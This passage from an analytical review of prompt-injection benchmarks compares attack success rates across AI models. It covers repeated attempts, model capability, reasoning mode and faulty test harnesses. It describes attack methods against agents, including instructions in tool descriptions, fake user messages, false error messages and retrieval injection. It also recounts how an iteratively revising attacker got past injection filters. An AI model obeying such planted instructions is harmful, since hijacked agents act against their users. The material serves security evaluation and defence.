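The attempts were clearly not independent draws with the same chance of success, because some scenarios were harder than others and participants could spend their time where they were succeeding. In an extreme case, if the success rate were 1.42% in 13 scenarios and zero in the other 24, the average would still be 0.5%, but 324 attempts on each scenario would break about 13 of them, compared with about 30 if every scenario had a 0.5% success rate.

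Differences in difficulty always pull the average below the formula's prediction, because a higher *p* in the easy scenarios raises the average less than a lower *p* in the hard ones reduces it. Raising *p* from 0% to 1% adds 63 percentage points to the chance of a break within 100 attempts, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds almost nothing.

Results from Anthropic's models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for one, ten and 100 attempts in a Gray Swan test that uses especially strong attacks. VentureBeat reported rates for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface. Schneier's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.

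| Model | ASR for one attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

The formula estimates the rate fairly well for 10 or 15 attempts but poorly for 100 or more, so a researcher who wants the rate for 100 attempts has to run all 100.

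An attacker who learns from failures could push the rate in the other direction, because later attempts would be better than earlier ones. In the competition, successes against each model rose roughly linearly with the number of attempts. For a few models, they rose faster at times, possibly because someone found an effective attack and others reused it.

The number of attempts also changes how far apart two models appear. Suppose attacks succeed 1% of the time against one model and 12% against another, a twelvefold gap like the one in CAISI's comparison. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 14% and 85%, a ratio of six. With 100 attempts, it would be 63% and almost 100%, a ratio of only 1.6. A claim that one model is several times safer than another is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

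The right number of attempts depends on the attacker and may differ from the number of payloads the victim receives. An attacker with access to the same product can make 100 attempts on their own copy and send only the attack that worked. That attack may still fail against the victim, but it is much more likely to succeed than an untested one. For a widely available product, the rate for 100 attempts may therefore be more relevant than the rate for one, even if each user receives only one payload.

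A long run of failed attempts is also incomplete evidence. If 324 independent attempts on a scenario all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 3 ÷ 324, or 0.9%. With 6,000 failures, it would be 0.05%. But these limits apply only to further attempts like those already made. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) warned that 6,000 failed public attempts provide no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. He still advised against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage.

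### What the developers publish

Until recently, few developers published enough detail for such calculations. A June 2026 comparison by VentureBeat found that Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.8 covered four kinds of use and showed how the rate rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 had a single score on known attacks, and Google had published no injection benchmark for its Gemini 3 models. OpenAI has since retired that test and now reports rates for one, ten and 15 attempts.

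| Model | Test | Published by | Attempts | Safeguards | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Browser, adaptive attacker | Anthropic | 100 per environment, rate per attack | Off | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Same | Anthropic | Same | On | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | Anthropic | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Same | Anthropic | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's saved attacks | Anthropic | 15 | Unclear | 2.0% |
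| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's saved attacks | Anthropic | 15 | Unclear | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan's saved attacks | OpenAI | 15 | Unclear | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan's saved attacks | OpenAI | 15 | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, run by OpenAI | OpenAI | Rate per attack | Unclear | 0.21% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan's own tracker | Gray Swan | 15 | Unclear | 2.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan's own tracker | Gray Swan | 15 | Unclear | 2.5% |

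The two rates for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by seven points, although the model, the source of the attacks and the number of attempts are nominally the same. This is a reason not to compare models across system cards. OpenAI's figure comes from 1,810 attacks collected in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic may have used a different selection. OpenAI also notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions of those models.

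Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% come from different cards, so the gap between them is uncertain. If OpenAI's version of the test is harder by the same proportion for every model, Astra's rate on Anthropic's version would be about 6.3%, still three times Opus 5's. But the difference may not be proportional, and the safeguards may also have differed.

Astra's rates in the two tests are also far apart. GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacker, succeeded in 0.21% of its attacks on Astra, down from 3.77% against GPT-5.6 Sol. At a 0.21% success rate, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once only 3.1% of the time, well below the 8.5% in Gray Swan's test. The scenarios differ, but one would expect this gap if Astra had learned to resist OpenAI's attacker better than other attackers. The Gray Swan result is the better guide to how Astra handles unfamiliar attackers.

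Anthropic's 1.4% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 in the browser can't be compared with the same model's 63% for 100 attempts in Gray Swan's test. Anthropic also allowed its adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment, but it reported the share of all attacks that succeeded, not the share of environments in which at least one did.

Those results do show how much safeguards can help. An older set reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while the improved set reduced it to 1.4%. The improved set also reduced the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8% to 1.9%, which almost eliminated the difference between the two models. On a graphical interface, Opus 4.6 still had a rate of 57.1% after 200 attempts with safeguards. A company that uses the model through its own software may not get the vendor's safeguards, in which case the figures without them are the relevant ones.

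Opus 5 had an attack success rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own tests, according to The Decoder. Even if the scenarios were independent, the Wilson interval would run from 0% to 2.9%. The result is impressive, but it applies only to Anthropic's browser software and the attacks Anthropic tried.

The Gemini 4 figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results for different models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Anthropic's models came close behind the two Gemini models, and that Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was compromised 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, which makes them more independent than those in a developer's own card.

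Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they don't end up in training data. The list should therefore go out of date more slowly, though outsiders can't inspect the attacks. It will still go out of date to some extent, because after the 2026 competition the company gave each participating developer the attacks on that developer's own models and on open models.

A different set of attacks can still change the measured success rate. The security company PromptArmor claims that *FrontierBreach*, its benchmark of long office tasks, has the highest attack success rates on frontier models from every provider and is the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's rate of 2.5% for that model contradicts the second claim, unless PromptArmor made that claim before the tracker appeared. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so the first claim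 needs an independent test, ideally one that runs both sets of attacks on the same models with the same number of attempts.

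## Comparing models: does capability raise susceptibility?

Wang and colleagues found that the more capable models in MCPTox, their benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions, were often easier to hijack. They suggest that an agent that is good at following its user's instructions may also be good at following an attacker's. If the pattern holds generally, each new generation of models will be more susceptible unless developers counteract it. However, two large studies from 2026 found no such pattern. The studies disagree partly because researchers measure capability differently, by a model's size, its use of reasoning, its exam scores or the number of tasks it completes.

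### Qwen3 with and without reasoning

Alibaba's Qwen3 models are useful for this question because a researcher can switch their reasoning mode on or off. With reasoning on, the model writes out its thinking before it acts. Wang and colleagues tested four sizes in both modes:

| Parameters | ASR, reasoning off | ASR, reasoning on | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 14.0% | 41.8% | 27.8 points |
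| 14 billion | 5.1% | 27.1% | 22.0 points |
| 32 billion | 23.7% | 58.5% | 34.8 points |
| 235 billion | 17.2% | 50.6% | 33.4 points |

Reasoning raised the attack success rate (ASR) substantially at every model size. Each row compares the same model with and without reasoning on the same test cases, so this is fairly good evidence about the effect of reasoning in these models. The four increases average 29.5 points. Wang and colleagues report an average of 27.8 points, but that is the increase for the 8B model alone.

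The evidence on size is much weaker. Wang and colleagues support their claim by noting that the 32B model had a higher rate than the 8B model, but the 14B model had the lowest rate in both modes and the 235B model had a lower rate than the 32B model. The 235B model uses only about 22 billion parameters at a time. If it is ranked by that number, the rates rise from 14B to 22B to 32B, but the 8B model still doesn't fit. Two Llama models do fit the claim, with rates of 14.1% at 8B and 24.6% at 70B. Six models from two families are too few to establish a trend.

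Comparisons between developers don't show whether capability raises susceptibility either. Wang and colleagues describe Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model with an ASR of 70.2%, as one of the more powerful models. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is stronger on most tests, had an ASR of 34.3%.

Reasoning may have raised the rates by helping the models notice the payload. In an implicit-trigger attack, the agent has to connect the user's request with a rule in the description of a tool that the user never mentioned. With plain payloads, reasoning raised the average rate more than fivefold for these attacks, from 5.2% to 28.4%, but only slightly more than doubled it for parameter tampering, from 22.0% to 49.0%. If this explanation is right, the models without reasoning often resisted only because they overlooked the rule. But the two increases are similar in percentage points (23 and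 27), so the support is modest. A more direct test would be to count how often the models' reasoning mentions the planted rule.

### MCP Security Bench

*MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) goes further and describes an "inverse scaling law" between capability and security. The benchmark has 405 attack tools, made by altering the names, descriptions, parameters or responses of 304 ordinary tools. Combining these with 65 user tasks and six attacker tasks gave 2,000 attack instances. The tools actually run, and a program then inspects the agent's workspace, for example to see whether a sensitive file has changed.

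MSB has 12 attack types. Five use a single method:

- **Prompt injection:** the tool's description contains an instruction for the agent. The average ASR was 20.2%.
- **Out-of-scope parameter:** the tool asks for information it doesn't need, such as the name of the model. The average was 76.5%.
- **User impersonation:** the tool's output pretends to be a message from the user (45.7%).
- **False error:** the output claims that the tool will work only after the agent follows an instruction (39.2%).
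- **Retrieval injection:** an honest tool returns data that contains an instruction (20.0%).

The other seven types are combinations. Five add a trick that gets the agent to choose the attacker's tool, such as a name very similar to an honest tool's, and two pair a poisoned description with a deceptive output.

Zhang and colleagues tested ten models and gave each attack type equal weight in a model's average:

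| Model | ASR | User tasks completed under attack | Net Resilient Performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 34.1% | 27.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23.4% | 37.5% | 28.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 27.1% | 32.5% | 23.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.3% | 32.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5 | 37.2% | 84.3% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.6% | 61.0% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 47.2% | 51.2% | 27.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 52.5% | 73.9% | 35.1% |
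| GPT-4o-mini | 58.6% | 72.0% | 29.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 60.9% | 86.4% | 33.7% |

The mean ASR was 40.35%. (The paper's introduction mentions nine models and a peak of 75.83%, which don't match its results tables.)

Models that completed more of their users' tasks were generally easier to attack. The correlation between task completion rate and attack success rate (ASR) is 0.81, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. GPT-5 is the main exception, with a high completion rate and a below-average ASR.

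Size doesn't explain the pattern. Qwen3 8B had a much higher ASR than Qwen3 30B, but it also completed more tasks. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B are the same size, yet Llama 3.3 completed far more tasks and had twice the ASR, so the difference presumably comes from training.

The 0.81 is weaker evidence than it looks, because both columns come from the same runs and depend on the agent calling tools. A model that works badly with this harness will complete few tasks and few attacks, however capable it is elsewhere. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, completed slightly fewer tasks than Llama 3.1 8B, which is much weaker on most tests.

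The last column is a score that Zhang and colleagues devised to combine usefulness and security:

Net Resilient Performance = user tasks completed under attack × (1 − ASR)

For GPT-5, this is 84.3% × (1 − 37.2%), or about 53%. Unlike the ASR, this score doesn't favour an agent that does nothing. It also accounts for any drop in task completion caused by a defence. Adding a classifier that blocks risky tool interactions lowered GPT-5's ASR from 37.2% to 33.4%, but it also lowered task completion from 84.3% to 70.1%, so the score dropped to 46.7%. Across the ten models, the classifier lowered the mean ASR by 11.7 points but raised the mean score by only 1.2 points.

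A buyer can't tell from a single score which risk they are taking. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 3.3 70B have nearly the same Net Resilient Performance, but DeepSeek's ASR is 14 points higher. A company whose agent can make payments would probably prefer the Llama model even if it completed fewer tasks.

The score also doesn't measure how often a model both completes the user's task and resists the attack. If both of GPT-5's rates cover the same runs, it did so in between 47% and 63% of them, depending on how often it failed at both in the same run. Counting the successful runs directly would be easy and would give a more meaningful figure.

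### Exam scores and susceptibility

Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates in Gray Swan's public competition with the 13 models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The correlation was −0.31, so attacks succeeded slightly less often on models with higher scores, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.3). In INFUSE, the benchmark of command-line agents, Nguyen and colleagues found a correlation of −0.28 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

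Both correlations are imprecise, with approximate 95% confidence intervals of −0.74 to 0.29 for the competition and −0.68 to 0.25 for INFUSE. These results are hard to reconcile with a correlation as strong as MSB's but compatible with a weak tendency in either direction. The INFUSE figure covers only 16 of the 19 models. The omitted models include GPT-5, whose fairly high ASR would probably have weakened the negative correlation, and GPT-5.4, whose below-average ASR would probably have strengthened it.

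Exam scores are also an indirect test of the original claim, which is about following instructions and using tools. A model can get better at science questions without getting better at either.

In INFUSE, the number of steps a model usually took predicted attack success better than its exam score did. Models that took more steps on tasks without an attack had higher attack success rates (a correlation of about 0.50). Within individual models, task length had almost no correlation with attack success, which counts against the explanation that attacks succeed more often on these models because they read more payloads.

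Comparing models from one developer removes some of the differences in training. In the competition, the ASR fell from 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5, so the most capable model was the most resistant. Part of this trend arises because an attack counted as successful only if the agent's reply hid it. Dividing each rate by the share of harmful actions that met this requirement gives about 3.1% for Haiku, 2.7% for Sonnet and 2.1% for Opus. The order stays the same, but Haiku's rate is about 1.5 times Opus's instead of 2.6 times.

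The INFUSE results within model families are mixed. The larger Llama and Gemma models had lower rates than the smaller ones, but Qwen2.5 32B had a higher rate than Qwen2.5 14B (25.7% versus 20.9%).

Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training matter more than its general capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on GPQA Diamond, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% of the time against Kimi.

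### Obeying an attacker and completing the attack

An attack can fail because the agent ignores the payload, or because the agent obeys it and then makes a mess of the job. When success means a completed attack, the rate is the product of two shares:

ASR = share of runs in which the agent obeys × share of those in which it completes the attack

Suppose a weak model obeys 60% of the time and completes 25% of the attacks it attempts, so its attack success rate (ASR) is 15%. A strong model obeys only 30% of the time but completes 95% of its attempts, so its ASR is 28.5%. By this measure, the strong model appears almost twice as susceptible even though it obeys half as often.

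WASP, a benchmark in which agents browse simulated GitLab and Reddit websites, measures the two stages separately. Its intermediate rate counts every run in which the agent starts the attacker's task at any point, while its end-to-end rate counts only the runs in which the agent finishes it (*Meta-SecAlign*, 2025). Evtimov and colleagues, who introduced WASP in 2025, call it "security by incompetence" when agents start the attacker's task but can't complete it. That protection will disappear as agents become more competent.

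Other researchers don't always keep WASP's two rates apart. *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites success rates of 16% to 86% for WASP without saying which stage they measure, though the range appears to refer to agents that started on the attacker's task. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) counts starting on the attacker's task as a successful attack, to be cautious. This makes sense when testing a defence, but a reader could easily mistake the resulting rate for the share of attacks that did harm.

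The results in INFUSE resemble the invented example. Llama 3.2 3B had an ASR of 29.9% according to the model judge, which counts any influence on the agent, but 16.2% according to the programs, which count only concrete results. GPT-5's rates were 26.3% and 25.8%. The two models were influenced about equally often, but GPT-5 seems to have been much better at carrying out the attack. The comparison is only approximate, because the programs also produced some false alarms.

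How strongly susceptibility appears to rise with capability depends on the scorer. One can measure capability in INFUSE by the share of user tasks that passed the test scripts during attacks. Across the same 19 models, the correlation between this share and the ASR is 0.11 using the judge's verdicts and 0.58 using the programs'. MSB also relies on programs that check for concrete results, so scoring probably explains part of its disagreement with INFUSE. However, some of the 0.58 may come from the false alarms, since an agent that gets more work done has more chances to match a program's pattern by accident.

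If competence causes inverse scaling, the effect should eventually run out. For a model that completes 25% of the attacks it attempts, greater competence could quadruple the ASR, even if the model obeys no more often. For a model that already completes 95%, it could raise the ASR by only about a twentieth. After that, nearly all further change would have to come from how often the model obeys.

Competence at completing attacks is a less convincing explanation for the MCPTox results, because the agent usually needs to write only one correct tool call. A more likely explanation for Qwen3's much higher rates with reasoning is that the model notices the payload more often or follows it more readily.

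### Training, generation, reasoning and attack type

Security training has the clearest effect of the possible explanations. Nguyen and colleagues compared Meta-SecAlign with the original Llama models at two sizes:

| Size | ASR before security training | ASR after |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 25.8% | 11.5% |
| 70 billion parameters | 29.6% | 7.8% |

The larger model had a slightly higher rate before the training and a slightly lower one afterwards. The confidence intervals for the two sizes overlap in both columns, so this reversal may be due to chance. The original models also come from different Llama versions, 3.1 and 3.3. The training made a much bigger difference than size, and there is no sign that the larger model was harder to protect.

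A new generation of models usually has both more capability and more security training, so it's hard to tell which one changed its susceptibility to attacks. In Shaikh and Montaruli's tests of poisoned metadata, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5. This is good evidence that a developer can improve both security and capability, but it doesn't show that the extra capability made the model safer.

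*CAVEAT* (2026) found improvement across generations in a related test, in which an online shop steers agents away from the best purchase. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5 never made the best purchase, GPT-5.5 made it 11.7% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol made it 51.7% of the time. The two smaller GPT-5.6 models, Luna and Terra, made it 0% and 11.7% of the time. This test partly measures ability, because the agent has to work out which product is best, whereas it can resist a planted instruction by ignoring it.

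Studies have found conflicting effects of reasoning on susceptibility. Reasoning raised the ASR of every Qwen3 model in MCPTox, but Dziemian and colleagues found that the saved competition attacks succeeded 30% of the time on Kimi K2 with thinking and 35% without it. Some of those attacks came from participants working against the thinking version, which should have made its success rate higher. However, Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking as a separately trained model, so the gap may reflect training as well as reasoning. In *CAVEAT*, more reasoning effort improved GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 51.7% to 90.0%, while GPT-5.5 improved from 11.7% to 50.0% at medium effort and then levelled off.

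*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) studied harmless but distracting instructions in reference texts. It found that larger models could be more easily distracted, and that reasoning made the problem worse except in large mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time. Kimi K2 is one of these models, and its result fits this finding. The 235B Qwen3 model is another, but reasoning almost tripled its ASR in MCPTox.

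One possible explanation is that reasoning gives a model more opportunity both to notice an instruction and to question where it came from. Reasoning might then help a model trained to be suspicious of tool text, but make a model without that training follow the payload more reliably. None of these studies tested this directly. A direct test would run the same attacks on a model before and after security training, with reasoning on and off each time.

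The type of attack can reverse a comparison entirely, as two of the models in MSB show:

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in a description | 2.6% | 48.9% |
| User impersonation | 91.8% | 0.3% |
| False error | 64.9% | 1.3% |
| Retrieval injection | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Out-of-scope parameter | 95.0% | 98.8% |

GPT-5 almost never obeyed a tool output disguised as a message from the user, but it was far more likely than GPT-4o-mini to obey an instruction in a tool's description. Its training may have taught it to distrust tool outputs but not tool descriptions, which MSB places in the system prompt, where the developer's instructions normally go. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

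MSB gives considerable support to the idea that more capable models are more susceptible to instructions in tool descriptions. The rates were 66.9% for Claude Sonnet 4, 52.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48.9% for GPT-5 and 18.4% for DeepSeek-V3.1. None of the other six models, which include all the Llama and Qwen models, exceeded 5%.

The wording of the payload seems to matter here too. MSB adds a bare instruction to the description, without the trigger and reason in MCPTox's payloads. GPT-4o-mini obeyed 61.8% of MCPTox's payloads but 2.6% of MSB's. Qwen3 8B obeyed 1.0% of MSB's, and had similarly ignored InjecAgent's payloads in descriptions. MSB suggests this result applies mainly to weaker models. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed bare instructions more than half the time.

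These models date from 2025 or earlier. The newest Claude models rarely obeyed Shaikh and Montaruli's poisoned metadata, so greater capability doesn't inevitably make a model more susceptible.

Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four agent-safety benchmarks to check whether the benchmarks rank models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when the rankings are identical and close to 0 when they have little in common, and got 0.10 (p = 0.94). Only some of the benchmarks test injection, so one wouldn't expect perfect agreement. The study's AgentDojo rates may also be inverted, which would have affected the result. Even so, a claim that capable models are either more or less "secure" needs to specify the attacks.

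### A comparison that would isolate capability

*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) comes fairly close to isolating the effect of model size. It tests several sizes of Qwen2.5 on 480 prompts, built from 40 payloads, six ways of framing them and two kinds of harmless data. The 7B and 14B models reached at least 90% accuracy on the same tasks without an attack, so a low attack success rate could not be explained by a general inability to do the tasks. Attacks succeeded 47.0% of the time against the 7B model and 42.5% against the 14B model. The rate was 27.1% for Llama 3.1 8B, which had similar accuracy.

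The rates for the Qwen and Llama models of similar size differ by about 20 points, while doubling the size of the Qwen model changed its rate by less than five. However, the researchers compressed the 14B model to fit it on their hardware, which could have affected its rate. The prompts are also much simpler than the work of an agent that makes a series of tool calls.

A better experiment would compare models of several sizes from one developer, all trained on the same data and given the same amount of security training. Each would run in the same harness, with reasoning on and off. The researcher would first check which of the attacker's tasks each model could complete as ordinary requests, then run the attacks and count separately how often the agent read the payload, tried to obey it, and completed the attack. The experiment would need several types of attack, because a result for tool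 outputs might not hold for tool descriptions.

If larger models tried to obey more often, the original claim would be right, at least for those attacks. If they only completed more of the attacks they tried, they would be more capable than the small models but no more susceptible. Training a second set of models without the security training would show whether that training becomes more or less effective as models get larger.

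Few people outside the AI companies can afford to train such a series. An outside researcher could approximate one by giving the same security training to every size of model in one open family. This would cost much less than training from scratch, but it couldn't remove existing differences between the models.

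## Faults in the test that distort the rate

A test can run without an error and still fail to measure whether the agent obeys an attack. For example, a mistake in the harness may keep the payload out of the text the model reads. The agent then does the user's task, and the scoring program finds no attack and counts the run as resistance. This lowers the final rate, but the rate still looks normal. Other mistakes raise it. Someone usually has to read the run's transcript, or trace, to tell which has happened.

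| Fault | Usual effect on the ASR | What the trace shows |
|---|---|---|
| The payload never reaches the model | Down | The planted text is in none of the model's inputs |
| The target action is impossible | Down | The agent tries to obey and gets an error, or the tool it needs doesn't exist |
| The run ends early | Down | The last entry is a time or cost limit, with no final reply |
| The scoring rule is too strict | Down | The agent carries out the attack in a form the rule doesn't recognise |
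| The scoring rule matches the wrong call | Up | The call that counted contains the user's values, not the attacker's |
| The harness chooses the attacker's tool | Up | The tool is in the agent's plan, but the model never put it there |
| The payload replaces data the task needs | Little, but utility falls | The file the agent read lacks the information the user asked about |

### An audit of one benchmark

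*Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audits an existing benchmark of indirect prompt injection and builds a corrected harness. A test case has schema validity if its file has the right fields in the right format. The benchmark fell short on all three things that measurement validity also requires: the payload has to reach the agent, the user's task has to be possible with the files and tools provided, and only the attacker's action may trigger the success condition.

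The benchmark's harness inserted a payload only if a free-text field in the test case matched one of four fixed phrases. Most of the scenarios used other wording, so 39 of the 43 payloads never reached the agent. The harness gave no warning and counted all 39 as attacks. This fault would normally lower the attack success rate, but here the agent still encountered the default content of a shared environment, which contained one crude payload, so the benchmark was in effect repeating a single attack dozens of times.

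The scoring program counted an attack as successful if the agent used any tool on the attacker's list, whatever the arguments. Many of the users' tasks needed the same tools, so an agent that queried a database at the user's request would count as hijacked even if it had ignored the attacker's query. On the same 258 recorded attack runs, Shaw measured an attack success rate of 21.7% by tool name alone and 1.2% when the arguments also had to match the attacker's aim. Of about 56 runs that the name-only rule counted as successes, 53 were false alarms.

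This eighteenfold difference depends on how often the user and the attacker need the same tools, so it can't be used to correct the results of other benchmarks. The 258 runs appear to be the same 43 attacks repeated across six combinations of model and defence, so the three real successes may all come from one attack.

Another defect inflated the rate at which defences appeared to block harmless tasks. The benchmark counted every failed harmless task as wrongful blocking, even if the harness had not supplied the file the user asked about or the model couldn't call tools. As a result, even runs with no defence had a high rate of wrongful blocking. Shaw's correction lowers the rate from 10.3% to 6.7% on identical traces, but some of the problem remains, since the new harness still reports 7.7% for GPT-5.6 Terra with no defence. Adding a model that judges each tool call raises that figure to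 11.5%, but only the difference, about two tasks in 52, can be attributed to the defence.

The benchmark's developers had saved only percentages, so nobody could have found these defects from the results. Shaw found them by comparing the code with the test cases.

### Two claims that did not survive

Llama 3.1 8B had an ASR of 62.8% in the old harness and 0% in the new one, even though it read the payload in 41 of the new harness's 43 attacks. This drop compares different runs, whereas the drop from 21.7% to 1.2% came from rescoring the same runs. The old harness mostly used one crude payload, which the model may well have obeyed some of the time, while the new one used subtler payloads that take several steps to carry out. Shaw warns against treating the 0% as evidence that the model is safe. With 43 attacks, the Wilson interval extends to 8.2%, and the same model obeyed about a fifth of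 the payloads in both MSB and INFUSE.

The other claim was that Gemma 4 12B had a "tool-binding barrier" and couldn't use tools, because it had failed every harmless task in earlier tests. It had failed because the test environment lacked the files and data the tasks mentioned. In Shaw's harness, it made valid calls in all ten trivial tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B did fail all ten, because it wrote ordinary text instead of tool calls, so Shaw reports its security as unmeasurable.

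Shaw doesn't name the benchmark, so readers can't tell which published rates have these defects. The audit is good evidence of how large such errors can be, but it covers one benchmark and doesn't show how common they are.

### Tools forced on the agent

Agent Security Bench, published in 2025, is one of the benchmarks that Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) criticise by name in *Indirect Prompt Injections*. The agent splits each task into at least two stages and chooses tools for each. The harness then adds the attacker's tool to every stage, whether or not the agent chose it, and counts any call to that tool as a successful attack.

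In one case, the user asks about the risks and returns of investing in a new sector. The agent plans to fetch market data and then use a portfolio tool. The harness then changes the plan so that both stages list those two tools and a third one for loan fraud, as if the agent had picked it.

InjecAgent also guarantees that the agent encounters the payload, but it lets the agent decide how to respond. Agent Security Bench is supposed to measure that decision, but it makes part of it for the agent by adding the attacker's tools to the plan. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues stopped adding these tools to the plan but left them available, GPT-4o's attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3%.

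Even the repaired version may overstate how often agents obey the payload. Its attack success rate for Llama 3.3 70B is 52.9%, but that model tends to call every available tool at every stage, so some of those calls may have nothing to do with the payload. Calling every tool also earned the model a perfect utility score, because the benchmark checks only which tools the agent called. The tools return the same fixed text whatever input the agent sends.

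### Payloads that overwrite the task

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found payloads in AgentDojo that replaced information the user's task required. In one banking task, the payload replaced the items and amounts on a bill, so no agent could have worked out what to pay. Some of the utility checks were also too strict. When a user wanted an article summarised and sent to a colleague, the check required exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox. If the agent sent the summary but also obeyed an attacker's instruction to message the same person, the check would mark the user's task as failed even though the agent had completed it.

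Correcting both kinds of fault raised GPT-4o's utility under attack from 60.9% to 72.2%, so the faults had made the attacks look more disruptive than they were. The attack success rate (ASR) barely changed, from 34.2% to 34.3%.

One of the corrected checks may be too lenient. In the transcript that Bhagwatkar et al. print for the summary task, the agent sends the colleague only the attacker's link and gives the summary to the user, yet the revised check marks the task as passed. The other possibility is that the transcript leaves out a message.

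### A simple filter with near-perfect scores

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also tested a filter, which is a language model that rewrites each tool output to remove instructions unrelated to the user's task. They used GPT-4o as the agent and added τ-bench, a set of conversational tasks into which they inserted attacks of their own:

| Benchmark | ASR without the filter | ASR with the filter |
|---|---|---|
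| AgentDojo | 57.7% | 0% |
| τ-bench | 56.1% | 0% |
| InjecAgent | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| Agent Security Bench, original version | 68.8% | 16.3% |

(The unfiltered rates for AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench differ from those above because they come from different runs, and for AgentDojo from a different attack template.)

They claim perfect security on all four benchmarks, but the table supports this for only two. They attribute the attacks that still succeed on Agent Security Bench to attack tools whose output looks harmless, so the filter has nothing to remove.

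A score of 0% could mean that the filter is excellent or that the attacks are easy to spot. To find out which, the researchers attacked the filter in three stages on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, using each later stage only on cases where the previous one had failed. The benchmark's own attacks all failed. More deceptive templates raised the attack success rate to 12.5%, and a model that was told about the filter and revised its payloads over ten rounds raised it to 30.0%. Another published filter let through 8.0% of the benchmark's own attacks and 75.5% after all three stages. The benchmark's attacks therefore made both filters look much stronger than they were.

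Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise researchers to stop using results from InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench, and to use their revised version of AgentDojo. They have an interest in getting their revision adopted, but the forced tools are reason enough to distrust the original Agent Security Bench rates.

They object that InjecAgent has no utility score. This matters a great deal when testing a defence, which might lower the ASR by making the agent useless. It matters less when comparing undefended models, if other tests show that they can all use tools. A better reason to drop InjecAgent is that it no longer distinguishes between recent models, since 10 of the 12 that Li and colleagues tested obeyed none of its payloads. Adding the phrase that doubled GPT-4's rate lowered GPT-4o's from 8.3% to 3.8%. InjecAgent can still expose a very susceptible model, such as Llama 3.3 70B, which obeyed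 69.3% of the plain payloads and 93.0% of those with the phrase.

### Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the cost cap

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR of the 19 models in INFUSE, at 3.2%, which Nguyen and colleagues attribute to a cost cap that cut its runs short. The median limits are 30 steps and $1.50 in model fees per task. A fee limit allows expensive models fewer steps, and an attack counts as failed if the money runs out before the agent acts on the payload.

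A reader could have suspected this from the utility scores. Without any attack, Sonnet 4.6 completed 62.5% of its tasks, while Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and cheaper model from the same developer, completed 75.0%.

Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many runs the cap cut short, but their results allow a rough estimate of how much it could matter. Sonnet 4.6 completed the user's task in 42.5% of the runs under attack, and the cap presumably did not interfere with those. Even if they contained every success that the judge found, their ASR would be only 7.5% (3.2 ÷ 42.5), still lower than any other model's overall rate. The cap may have cut short any of the other 57.5%, and if all of them had otherwise ended in a successful attack, the overall ASR would have been about 61%. That is very unlikely, but the data are consistent with a rate well above 3.2%.

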